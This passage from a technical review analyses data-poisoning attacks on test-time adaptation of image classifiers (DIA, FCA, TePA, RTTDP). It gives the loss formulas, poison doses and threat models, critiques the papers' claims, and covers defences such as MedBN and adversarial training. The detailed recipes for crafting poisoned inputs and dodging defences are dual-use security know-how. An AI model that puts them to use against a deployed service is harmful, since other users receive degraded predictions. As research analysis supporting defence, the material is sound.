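| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
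| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5 | 98.7 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Attacks need far fewer poisoned images to succeed on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR sets. One likely reason is that ImageNet-C images are much larger and give the attacker more pixels to adjust. Wu and colleagues suggest that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack, but their evidence is mixed. A network with 16 such layers resisted better than one with 28 when the attacker used 40 poisoned images, but worse with 10.

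The indiscriminate version did less dramatic but broader damage. With a fifth of the batch poisoned, TENT's error on benign images rose from 10.5% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 33.3% to 54.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, poisoning a tenth of the batch raised the error from 45.5% to 75.0%. The stealthy version limited the accuracy loss for TeBN on CIFAR-10-C to about 2 percentage points and still succeeded in more than 75% of trials.

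An inspector would probably notice images with arbitrary pixel values. When Wu and colleagues limited the change to 8/255 per pixel, an almost invisible amount, the attacker needed about 32 images instead of 16 for near-certain success on ImageNet-C. They also disguised the poison as weather. Twenty images with artificial snowflakes, optimised for strength and direction, succeeded against TeBN in 64% of trials on snowy pictures, and optimised fog succeeded in 84% of trials on foggy ones.

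### Attacking without labels

The indiscriminate DIA objective contains the correct label of every benign image in the batch. Rifat and colleagues object that nobody in this situation has those labels. Even a malicious insider would see only the pictures and the model's answers. (The targeted version largely escapes the objection, since its formula contains only the wrong label that the attacker picked.)

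The obvious substitute for true labels is the model's own predictions, but Rifat and colleagues found that using them made DIA almost harmless. They attribute this to noise in the predicted labels, an explanation that is not wholly convincing because about four in five predictions on CIFAR-10-C were correct. Still, the drop in the attack's effectiveness shows that it depended heavily on the labels it received.

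FCA replaces the labels with geometry. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed late in the training of classifiers. In the network's last layer of features, images of one class gather around a common point (the class mean), the class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean, and the classifier in effect assigns each image to the nearest class mean. An attacker can then measure how badly a batch is going from the positions of the features. Rifat and colleagues start from the following decomposition of the risk, where $F_\theta(x)$ is the predicted class:

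$$R(\theta)=\Pr\big(F_\theta(x)\neq y\big)+\Pr\big(\text{a small change can flip } F_\theta(x)\big)\cdot\Pr\big(F_\theta(x)=y\big)$$

The last step of their proof treats "easy to flip" and "correct" as independent, which images near a class boundary usually violate. The formula is better read as a guide to designing the attack than as an exact result. It yields three terms, each a sum over the benign images, with $h_\theta(x)$ for an image's last-layer features and $d$ for a distance between feature vectors:

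$$\mathcal{L}_{ncc}=\sum_i d\big(h_\theta(x_i),\mu_{\hat c(x_i)}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{col}=\sum_i d\big(h_\theta(x_i),\mu_{\hat G}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{sc}=\sum_i d\big(h_\theta(x_i),h_{\theta'}(x_i)\big)$$

The nearest centroid loss $\mathcal{L}_{ncc}$ is the distance from each image to the mean of its predicted class, computed from the current batch. Raising it pushes images away from the class they seem to belong to. The feature collapse loss $\mathcal{L}_{col}$ is the distance to the mean of all features in the batch, and lowering it squeezes the classes together. Rifat and colleagues added it because class means from a small batch with uncertain predictions are unreliable. The feature scattering loss $\mathcal{L}_{sc}$ is how far each image's features move between the model before the update, $\theta$, and the model after it, $\theta'$. The attacker maximises

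$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{ncc}-\mathcal{L}_{col}+\mathcal{L}_{sc}\cdot p(\hat c)$$

where $p(\hat c)$, the probability the model gives its predicted class, stands in for the unknown chance that the prediction is right. Unlike the shortened DIA, FCA runs the service's actual update in each of its 100 rounds, so its attacker must know which TTA method is in use.

The third term, the scattering loss, raises the error most. On CIFAR-10-C with TENT, it alone raised the error from 19.7% to 33.1%, compared with 20.9% for the centroid loss alone and 23.0% for the collapse loss alone. All three together raised it to 38.0%. The scattering loss disturbs the features of benign images as much as possible and requires neither labels nor class means.

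### FCA against DIA on five methods

Rifat and colleagues compared the attacks on TeBN, TENT, EATA and two methods built to be more stable, SAR and SoTTA, which both drop uncertain images and steer the weights towards values where small changes have little effect. The attacker altered 40 images in each batch of 200, by at most 8/255 per pixel. The table gives the error on benign images in percent.

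| Test set | Attack | TeBN | TENT | EATA | SAR | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | none | 20.0 | 19.7 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| | DIA, true labels | 34.1 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| | DIA, predicted labels | 21.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | FCA | 38.9 | 38.0 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | none | 51.4 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| | DIA, true labels | 64.2 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 63.5 |
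| | DIA, predicted labels | 52.2 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| | FCA | 64.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet-C | none | 43.8 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| | DIA, true labels | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| | DIA, predicted labels | 46.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| | FCA | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.3 |

FCA used no labels, yet it beat the fully informed DIA by 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10-C. The two were within half a point of each other on CIFAR-100-C, and FCA was slightly behind on ImageNet-C. Rifat and colleagues suspect that FCA loses its advantage because neural collapse holds less exactly when there are more classes. The precautions in EATA, SAR and SoTTA hardly helped. Their filters remove uncertain images, but most FCA images had low entropy and so passed through.

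The harm grows with the attacker's share of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, FCA raised TENT's error to 24.8% with 10 poisoned images in a batch of 200, to 30.0% with 20, and to 48.2% with 80.

### What the attacker has to see

Both attacks assume a white-box attacker who has the model's current weights and can read the other users' images in the batch. Wu and colleagues and Rifat and colleagues both imagine a malicious insider who provides this access. The insider must also work fast or delay the queue, because hundreds of optimisation rounds have to run after the last benign image arrives and before the service processes the batch.

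Knowing the model's current weights matters less to these attacks than seeing other users' images in the batch. When Rifat and colleagues gave the attacker only the source model's weights, the error FCA caused on CIFAR-10-C with TENT fell from 38.0% to 36.0%, and the error DIA caused using true labels fell from 33.6% to 31.8%. This is plausible, since TENT changes few parameters and the batch statistics depend mostly on the images. Wu and colleagues concede that an attacker may not be able to see other users' images, and suggest using images from the internet instead. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) later found in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that DIA did much less harm when the attacker had neither the current weights nor the benign images.

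Most newer attacks don't use the model's current weights, but one variant in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) does. The paper studies federated adaptation, in which many participants adapt their own copies of a model and a server periodically merges the results. In the white-box variant, the attacker has the current weights, the gradients and the benign users' samples. This variant did more damage than the one that uses a surrogate model, but *FedPoisonTTP* describes full access as unrealistic and treats the result as an upper bound. Both variants did more damage when the server merged more often, so in this setting the harm spreads beyond a single batch.

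*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that also works through the shared batch but needs only the source weights and the attacker's own images. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a patch on an object, and wants the model to give a chosen wrong label to any picture that contains it while treating all other pictures normally. The attacker repeatedly splits a private collection into mock victims with the trigger, altered helper images, and mock bystanders, and optimises the helpers so that the mock victims change label and the bystanders do not. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, so the method gives priority to the wrong label. The attack succeeded on about 90% of triggered inputs, provided that the helpers and the victim were in the same batch.

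### The median as a reply

An attack that works by shifting a mean should be weaker against a statistic that is harder to shift. Park and colleagues' MedBN replaces the mean in each normalisation layer with the median, and computes the variance around that median. One image can move a mean arbitrarily far, but the median of the batch stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. In the example of ten activations, the median stays near 0 and the victim's normalised activation is about 0.15, smaller than it should be but with the right sign. Against a white-box attacker who knew of the defence, MedBN cut the success of targeted attacks on TeBN from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, it raised the error on ImageNet-C by about 3 points. Rifat and colleagues dispute the defence, reporting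 that images crafted against ordinary batch normalisation still degraded models with MedBN. This is consistent with the fact that one extreme value can still inflate the variance.

### Harm to the batch or harm to the model

Su and colleagues argue that results like DIA's may overstate the danger of adaptation. The attacker optimises the poison on the same benign images used to measure its success, so the poison may fit the statistics of that batch rather than corrupt the learning process, in which case the damage would be limited to that batch.

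DIA's results support the objection. The attack was strongest on TeBN, which learns nothing, and dropping the parameter update from the attack's optimisation changed little. When Wu and colleagues made TENT learn five times faster on ImageNet-C, the success rate with five poisoned images fell from 75.7% to 52.0%, so the learning hindered the attack. MedBN's results also support the objection, since changing the statistics alone removed most of the harm to TENT. FCA includes the update in its optimisation, but it raised the error of TeBN as much as that of the four methods that learn, and all the harm to TeBN is confined to the batch.

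Neither paper measured what happened to a clean batch after an attack. Wu and colleagues carried the trained parameters from one batch to the next, but they put new poison in every batch and counted success only within that batch. Rifat and colleagues let the model adapt up to a given batch, attacked the next one, and measured the error on the benign images in the attacked batch. They saw attacking a single batch as a strength, because an operator who often resets the model can defeat an attack that needs many poisoned batches in a row.

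A poisoned batch changes TENT's affine parameters, and the change carries over to later batches. With the settings Wu and colleagues used, one step moves each parameter by roughly 0.001, so a single poisoned batch probably has little effect on later users, but a long series of poisoned batches might have more.

Park and colleagues came closest to testing such a series. They compared attacking a single batch, after adaptation to benign ones, with attacking every batch from first to last. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% poisoned images, the indiscriminate attack raised TENT's error to 28.1% in the first case and 35.7% in the second, a difference they attribute to damage accumulating from earlier batches. But TeBN's error also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, and TeBN carries nothing over between batches. Something else about the set-ups must explain that rise, so the carried-over parameters account for perhaps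 3 of TENT's 7.6 points. Targeted attacks showed hardly any difference between the two set-ups. Since every batch in the series contained poison, the experiment also could not show whether TENT would have recovered on clean data.

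## The 2023 poisoning attacks on TTT, DUA, TENT and RPL

DIA and FCA need an insider who can read other people's images, and both harm images in the poisoned batch. Cong and colleagues studied an attacker with much less access and measured the effect on images that arrived after the poison. They tested their method, TePA (test-time poisoning attack), on TTT, DUA, TENT and RPL. It appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Ten images did serious damage in one case, while another took several thousand. Much of the difference comes from how much weight each method gives to a single incoming image.

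### An attacker who sees nothing of the model

The TePA attacker aims to lower accuracy for all users, without targeting a particular victim or wrong label. Cong and colleagues assume the attacker knows which adaptation method the service runs. They argue that such methods should be public so that outsiders can check their security, as cryptographers do with ciphers, and that services may settle on a few well-known methods anyway. The attacker can also upload images like any other user and collect images similar to the training data.

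The attacker never sees the model's weights, gradients, architecture or training settings, and makes no use of its answers. The attacker also can't control when the poisoned samples reach the model, which may already have adapted to any number of other people's images. These constraints are tighter than a black-box attacker's, although Su and colleagues class the attack as grey-box. One advantage is that the attacker sends no trial queries, so nothing unusual reaches the service before the poisoned samples do.

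The attack therefore works only if noise optimised against a surrogate model transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. Cong and colleagues trained their surrogates on 70,000 ImageNet pictures from the CINIC-10 dataset, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The target models were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which share no pictures with those 70,000.

The experiments tested transfer more severely for TENT and RPL than for TTT. The target networks were ResNets with 18 or 50 layers. The attacker's surrogate for TENT and RPL was VGG-11, which has a different design. The surrogate for TTT was a Y-shaped ResNet-18 that splits into two branches after the third block of layers. The CIFAR-10 targets split after the fourth block, but one of the two CIFAR-100 targets had the same architecture as the surrogate.

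### Making the poison

For three of the four methods, Cong and colleagues start from an ordinary picture and add noise with a transfer attack known as DIM. It refines the fast gradient sign method, which Perry had used as a baseline. DIM takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ that raise a loss $L$, and it accumulates the gradient $g$ over them:

$$g \leftarrow g+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1},\qquad x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

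The clipping keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With probability 0.5, DIM also resizes the picture at random before a step, so that the noise does not fit the peculiarities of the surrogate too closely. (The printed algorithm restarts each step from the original picture, which would limit the total change to a single step. This is probably a slip, since larger values of $\varepsilon$ made the attack stronger.)

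The default $\varepsilon$ is 32/255, an eighth of the full brightness range and four times the limit that Rifat and colleagues set for FCA. Noise of that size would often be visible on a small image. Cong and colleagues also tried 8/255 and 16/255 and found that smaller noise did less damage.

Against TTT, the attacker maximises the rotation loss. The attacker rotates the picture to each of its four orientations, takes 20 steps that make the surrogate misjudge that orientation, and goes through all four orientations three times. A single noise pattern has to work on all four rotated copies. Perry had produced a large rotation loss by laying the picture on its side, whereas TePA leaves it upright and makes its orientation hard to recognise. The noise transferred well to the target model, where benign samples had a rotation loss close to 0 and poisoned ones around 1.5. That is slightly worse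 than giving all four angles equal probability, which has a loss of $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

DUA has no loss, so its poison needs neither a surrogate nor any optimisation:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.8)$$

This is plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 11% of the brightness range. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and the formula as written changes about a quarter of the pixel values by more than $\varepsilon$. The result resembles a photo from a grainy sensor, and Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

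Against TENT, the attacker maximises the entropy of the surrogate's prediction in 200 steps of size 1/255. The attacker needs no label because entropy depends only on the prediction. Cong and colleagues then reuse the same images against RPL.

RPL stands for robust pseudo-labelling, which Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, proposed as a sturdier alternative to entropy minimisation. It takes the most probable class $i$ as the label and trains the affine parameters towards it. Training with pseudo-labels usually relies on cross-entropy, $-\log p_i$, which reacts strongly to wrong labels, and some of a model's own labels on unfamiliar images are bound to be wrong. Rusak and colleagues replaced it with the generalised cross-entropy, where $p_i$ is the probability of the chosen class:

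$$\ell(x,i)=\frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

RPL's generalised cross-entropy loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0. At $q=1$ it is the mean absolute error, which tolerates wrong labels better. Rusak and colleagues found that RPL consistently beat entropy minimisation on test sets of ImageNet's scale. Cong and colleagues set $q=0.8$. They reason that raising entropy lowers the leading class's probability, which also raises RPL's loss, so the same poison should work against both TENT and RPL.

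### Doses, and a number credited to the wrong method

The best-known result of the study is that ten poisoned samples cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Cong and colleagues attribute this result to TTT in the introduction of both the preprint and the published version, but to DUA in their results section. DUA must be correct, because the unattacked accuracy of 76.20% belongs to an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. The Y-shaped networks that TTT requires scored 65.2% and 71.4% on that dataset and over 92% on CIFAR-10, so none of them could have fallen from 76.20%. Cong and colleagues also state in the introduction that TTT's accuracy drops by 6.13 points when a tenth of the stream is poisoned, but they do not explain this figure in the results section.

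On glass blur, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted with TTT fell from 62.9% to 30.87% after 50 poisoned samples and to about 26% after 100. On uncorrupted images, the same 100 samples lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, from 93.5% to 86.6%. Cong and colleagues judge TTT the easiest of the four methods to attack. They plausibly attribute this to TTT updating its whole feature extractor, while the other methods change only the normalisation layers.

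Attacking TENT took many more poisoned images. After 8,000 of them, in 40 batches of 200, ResNet-18 lost 12.53 points on fog and 15.20 on contrast. RPL lost 7.73 and 10.07 points on the same two corruptions. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, TENT lost about 20 points on both original and glass-blurred images.

These image counts are hard to compare across methods. TENT and RPL update once per batch, so 8,000 images produce 40 updates, while TTT makes 50 updates on 50 images. TENT looks far less resistant when measured by updates than by images, although an attacker still has to send all 8,000 images.

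Under attack, TTT and DUA did worse on glass blur than their frozen source models, which scored 61.9% and 58.1%, but TENT and RPL often still did better than theirs. After 40 poisoned batches, a ResNet-50 with RPL classified 68.73% of the low-contrast images correctly, down from 81.30%. The same network scored 24.90% without adaptation. Most of the benefit of adaptation here comes from recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on each test batch. The test batches contained no poison, so the attack could affect the model only through its affine parameters.

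The doses above came in one uninterrupted run, but Cong and colleagues also mixed poison into a benign stream at random. When each image in TENT's 40 batches had a 20% chance of being poisoned, giving about 1,600 poisoned samples, accuracy fell by 2.90 points on original pictures, 6.60 on glass blur, 4.90 on fog and 11.60 on contrast. The drop on glass blur is more than half the 11.5-point gap between 40 fully poisoned batches and 40 benign ones. Perhaps the poisoned pictures in a mixed batch also distort the statistics for the benign ones, which then produce poor gradients too. For TTT, a stream of 100 images, half of them poisoned, lowered accuracy on original pictures from 93.43% to 88.50%.

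### Why ten images are enough against DUA

DUA adapts quickly by design. With its standard settings, the $k$-th image enters the running statistics with weight $r_k = 0.1\cdot0.94^k+0.005$. After $n$ images, the source model's own statistics retain the share

$$S_n=\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-r_k)$$

and the $n$ images hold the rest. The weight is still 7.8% for the fifth image and 5.9% for the tenth. Multiplying out the ten factors gives $S_{10}\approx0.447$, so the first ten images take about 55% of the running statistics, and the training set, with its tens of thousands of pictures, keeps 45%.

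Suppose the noise leaves the mean of some activation unchanged but makes its variance four times as large. After ten poisoned images, the running variance is $0.447\cdot1+0.553\cdot4\approx2.66$ times its original value. The layer then divides by a standard deviation 1.63 times too large, and the activations of clean images shrink to about 61% of their normal size. Similar errors occur in every normalisation layer.

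DUA's fast adaptation also helps it on benign images. In an experiment by Mirza and colleagues, the average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 49.2% to 36.4% after 5 images and to 28.3% after 25, then levelled off at 27.2% after about 100. The first 5 images account for 37% of the running statistics, so an attacker who sends the first images also benefits from their large weights.

An attacked model's accuracy follows the poison's share of the statistics fairly closely. The shares below come from the formula, and Cong and colleagues measured the accuracies (in percent) on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

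| Poisoned images, from the start | Their share of the statistics | Original pictures | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| 20 | 71% | 77.5 | 52.7 |
| 50 | 83% | 68.3 | 48.0 |
| 100 | 88% | 65.4 | 46.3 |
| 500 | 98% | 54.8 | 42.0 |

This network withstood the noise better than the ResNet-50 in the headline result, which lost 34 points to ten images.

The attack works this fast only on a model that has just begun to adapt. Once $r_k$ has fallen to its floor, each new image has little influence, and the influence of old poison halves about every 139 images. After 500 benign images, ten poisoned images would contribute under 5% of the statistics, compared with 55% on a fresh model, and twenty would contribute under 10%. When Cong and colleagues tested twenty poisoned images after 500 benign ones, accuracy on original pictures fell from 91.77% to 91.40%. On a fresh model,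 twenty poisoned images had reduced it from 93.0% to 77.5%.

The headline dose thus fits poorly with the study's threat model, in which the attacker cannot control the timing and may face a model that has already adapted to other images. An attacker could still wait for a service to launch or restart. Resets may help such an attacker, since an operator who restores the source statistics and restarts the momentum schedule also restores the large weights on early inputs.

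Mirza and colleagues shuffled the order of the test images 300 times and concluded that DUA works with test data in any order. But all the images in each of their tests had the same corruption. When the images differ, the early ones keep a greater influence on the model until enough later ones have replaced them.

The noise poison is also hard to distinguish from ordinary bad images. Cong and colleagues let DUA adapt to benign images with very low contrast, then tested it on other images. Accuracy on original images was 65.4%, the same as after 100 poisoned samples. On glass blur it was 39.3%, lower than after 500 poisoned samples. Cong and colleagues conclude that poison consistently does the most harm, but their DUA results on glass blur are an exception. DUA had adapted to the images it received, as intended, and it lost accuracy because it was tested on different ones.

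### Maximum entropy gives TENT nothing to learn

Cong and colleagues attribute the success of their poison to its high loss on the target model. This makes sense for TTT, because a high rotation loss comes with a large gradient, but high entropy does not necessarily come with one.

With two classes, let $z$ be the score of the leading class minus the score of the other, so that the leading class has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The push that one step of entropy minimisation gives to this gap is

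$$-\frac{dH}{dz}=z\,p\,(1-p)$$

The push is strongest at about 82% confidence. It is zero at 50% confidence, where the gap $z$ is zero, and close to zero when confidence is near 100%, because $1-p$ is then tiny. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives $z\tanh(z/2)=1$, which holds at $z\approx1.54$, or about 82% confidence.

RPL's push on the same gap is $p^{\,q}(1-p)$, which looks quite different:

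| Confidence in the leading class | Push under TENT | Push under RPL, $q=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.287 |
| 60% | 0.097 | 0.266 |
| 70% | 0.178 | 0.226 |
| 82% | 0.224 | 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.198 | 0.092 |
| 99% | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The gradient at maximum entropy is zero for any number of classes. If all $C$ classes have probability $1/C$, then $\log p_k=-\log C$ and $H=\log C$, so the gradient $p_k(\log p_k+H)$ is zero for each class. A picture that fully achieved the attacker's aim would therefore contribute no gradient to TENT's affine parameters. It would affect them only by taking up a place in the batch and diluting the gradients of the other pictures.

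Cong and colleagues' poison presumably worked because it did not push the target model to maximum entropy. The entropies they plotted for TENT's batches reach about 0.8, while the maximum for ten classes is $\ln 10\approx2.30$. Noise that left the surrogate undecided apparently left the target leaning towards one or a few classes, where the gradient is substantial. If the favoured class was often wrong, each step made the model more confident in its mistakes. If this explanation is right, a surrogate that imitated the target perfectly could produce weaker poison, and an attacker would do better to aim for about 82% confidence in a wrong class than for maximum entropy. The experiments did not test either idea.

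The optimiser may matter too. Cong and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces a small step. Adam, which TENT originally used on the CIFAR sets, scales its steps by the size of recent gradients. With Adam, a long run of very uncertain images could therefore move the parameters almost as far as ordinary images would, in directions that have little to do with the right answers.

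Judging by the table alone, uncertain pictures should harm RPL more than TENT, yet RPL lost less accuracy. Cong and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of RPL's loss values, but the range of a loss is a poor guide to the size of its gradients. The formulas offer another explanation. TENT's gradients are larger than RPL's above a confidence of about 75%, so TENT would change more if many poisoned pictures still left the target model fairly confident. The two methods may also have run at different learning rates. TENT gained more than RPL from benign data too, classifying 68.27% of the glass-blurred pictures correctly after 40 benign batches, against 64.87% for RPL.

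### Recovery on clean data

Cong and colleagues also tested whether a poisoned model can recover on unpoisoned data, a question Perry had left open. They poisoned a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, let it adapt to unpoisoned images, and measured its accuracy again. These images came from the same source as the test images, so a model tested on images with glass blur also adapted to images with glass blur. The figures below are accuracies in percent, and the last column is for a model that received the same unpoisoned data but was never poisoned.

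| Method | Poison, then clean data | Test images | Before | After the poison | After the clean data | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 400 images, then 5,000 | Glass blur | 62.9 | 24.0 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| | | Original | 93.5 | 80.4 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| DUA | 500 images, then 500 | Glass blur | 58.1 | 42.0 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| | | Original | 93.0 | 54.8 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| TENT | 40 batches, then 40 | Glass blur | 63.9 | 57.4 | 60.9 | 68.9 |
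| | | Original | 91.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| RPL | 40 batches, then 40 | Glass blur | 63.9 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.6 |
| | | Original | 91.6 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 92.1 |

DUA recovered almost completely, and the number of poisoned samples made little difference. On glass blur, 500 clean images brought accuracy back to 66.60% after 50 poisoned samples and to 66.17% after 500. Assuming the momentum schedule continued during recovery, poisoned samples still accounted for 6% to 8% of the running statistics at that point, too little to matter much. Recovery took many more images than the attack. After 20 poisoned samples, 100 clean images brought accuracy to 64.47%, still 2.5 points below that of a model that had never been poisoned.

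The order of clean and poisoned images affected DUA much more than TENT. When the 500 clean images came first and the 500 poisoned ones second, DUA ended at 44.43% instead of 66.17%. At the momentum floor, the last 500 images account for about 92% of the statistics, so the model mostly reflects whichever group came last. For TENT, the order of 40 clean and 40 poisoned batches changed the result on glass blur by only about a point (59.70% with the poison last, 60.90% with it first). Its affine parameters do not overwrite earlier updates the way a running average does.

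TTT also recovered fully, but slowly. After 400 poisoned samples, its accuracy on glass blur stayed at 22.4% after 50 clean images, then rose to 49.8% after 500 and 66.4% after 2,000. Even after only 100 poisoned samples, the model took more than 2,000 clean images to regain its lost accuracy. Until then, every user of the service would have received worse answers. Training the model on benign images beforehand gave little protection. Training on 5,000 of them raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned samples then lowered it by 22.6 points.

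"Recovered" is too strong a word for TENT and RPL, since neither fully closed its gap to the unpoisoned model within 40 clean batches (8,000 images). On original images, TENT's gap fell from 7.2 points to 3.2. On glass blur, it went from 6.5 points after the attack to 8.0 after the clean batches, because the unpoisoned model gained more from the same data. RPL's gaps shrank only slightly, to about 3 points on both test sets. Differences of about a point mean little with a test set of 1,000 images.

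Cong and colleagues write that the recovery of the target model is "inevitable" for their attacks, and they leave irreversible damage to future work. They describe the trends for all four methods as generally consistent and use DUA as their example. Their data support the claim for DUA and TTT, which recovered, but the damage to TENT and RPL partly persisted through 40 clean batches. TTT needed about 12 times as many clean images as poisoned ones to recover, and a test of TENT in that proportion would take some 500 batches, so a longer test might still have shown a full recovery. Recovery also requires continued updates, so a model frozen after the attack keeps the damage.

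Su and colleagues object that TePA injects its poison before adaptation starts, and they retested the attack with poison arriving during adaptation. The mixed streams and the runs that began with benign images partly address this objection, but most of the large drops came from models that had received only poison.

### Four defences

Cong and colleagues tested four defences, all on a ResNet-18 with TTT, using fog as the corruption and 100 poisoned samples. Three of the defences process incoming images to try to destroy the attack's noise. The operator has to apply these three to every image because the system cannot distinguish poisoned images from benign ones.

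- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in fewer bits (4 or 2 instead of 8), which rounds off small changes. Accuracy still fell as the poison accumulated.
- Random resizing and padding enlarges the picture from 32 pixels a side to a random size of up to 40 and fills the border with zeros. It did not weaken the attack either.
- JPEG compression also failed, and stronger compression lowered accuracy further.

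The fourth defence, adversarial training, changes the model before deployment. At each training step the operator crafts noise against the model's own rotation branch, then trains both branches on the clean and noisy pictures with correct labels for each. After this, 100 poisoned samples no longer reduced accuracy, although the operator had trained with noise of only 4/255 or 8/255. However, accuracy on benign pictures fell, and each epoch took about 13 times as long to train. Cong and colleagues state in their introduction that none of the four defences works, but adversarial training did block the attack, and their real objection is the lower accuracy and longer training. It also protects the model only against added noise. Perry's sideways photographs contain none, and a model that recognises orientation better might incur a larger loss on them.

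None of the four precautions changes how the model updates itself. For DUA, the experiments on sample order suggest an easier one: letting the model adapt to a hundred or so trusted images before opening it to the public. After 100 benign images, 20 poisoned ones lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on both original and glass-blurred images. This does not stop a persistent attacker, since 500 poisoned images in a row still brought accuracy on glass blur down to about 44%. Lowering the momentum floor would slow such an attack, but it would also slow adaptation to real changes in the weather, and recovery from poison, by the same factor.

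## A 2025 retest under realistic limits, including CoTTA

TePA did most of its harm to models that had received only poison, and DIA needed an insider who could read other users' images. At ICLR 2025, Su and colleagues presented an attack that needs neither advantage, in a setting they call realistic test-time data poisoning (RTTDP). They tested it on seven adaptation methods, including CoTTA, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Cong and colleagues had attacked. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised CoTTA's error by less than 2 percentage points and TENT's from 19.72% to 73.86%.

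### Three limits on the attacker

The attacker in RTTDP cannot see the model's current weights, because the service updates them on its own servers. At most, the attacker knows the architecture and the starting weights, for instance because the operator began with a public pre-trained network. The attacker also cannot see other users' images, and must submit the poison while the model is adapting to benign images, not in one block before anyone else has used the service.

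Su and colleagues also count trial images towards the attacker's share of the stream, because repeated submissions from one account could raise an alarm. This rules out the usual black-box attacks, which estimate a gradient by sending a model many slightly different versions of one image. Those attacks would struggle anyway, because the model changes after each query and the estimates soon become outdated.

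Other assumptions favor the attacker. The service returns the probability of every class, not just the top one. By default, half of the stream is poison. The noise may change a pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77/255, which is more than twice TePA's default limit and nearly ten times FCA's. This noise would be easy to see on a clean photograph, but Su and colleagues argue that heavy corruption makes it harder to notice, and all their tests used corruption level 5.

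### Copying the model from its answers

The attacker keeps a private copy of the model, a surrogate that starts from the source weights. For each poisoned batch, the attacker takes ordinary pictures with known labels and adds noise to them in 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the surrogate. The service receives the finished images once, answers with its probabilities $h(x;\theta_t)$, and updates its model. The attacker then trains the surrogate $\hat\theta_t$ for ten steps to give the same answers to the same images $\mathcal B_a$:

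$$\mathcal{L}_{dist}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B_a|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal B_a}\frac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and larger the more they differ. Training a model to reproduce another model's answers in this way is called distillation. This lets the surrogate follow the changes that adaptation makes to the real model. The poisoned images serve as the queries, so copying the model uses none of the attacker's budget.

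### Poison with ordinary features

Su and colleagues found it wasteful for an attacker who cannot see the benign images in a batch to optimise the poison on clean pictures of their own instead. The resulting poison spoiled the statistics of the batch it shared with those pictures but did little to images in other batches. The clean pictures also used up half of the attacker's queries.

They therefore dropped the clean pictures from the batch and made the surrogate misjudge the poison itself. The difficulty is that adversarial noise pushes an image's internal features far away from those of normal images, so what the model learns from the poison may not affect anyone else's pictures. A penalty counteracts this. Before each normalisation layer $l$, the attacker fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of the clean original, with mean $\mu^l_i$ and covariance $\Sigma^l_i$, and another to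 those of the poisoned version, with $\tilde\mu^l_i$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l_i$. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\mathcal B_a}\max_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal B_a|}\sum_{i}\mathcal L_{atk}(\tilde x_i;\hat\theta_t)+\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu^l_i,\Sigma^l_i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu^l_i,\tilde\Sigma^l_i)\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_{atk}$ is the attack objective. Each weight $\lambda_l$ starts at zero and grows for as long as the features at that layer differ.

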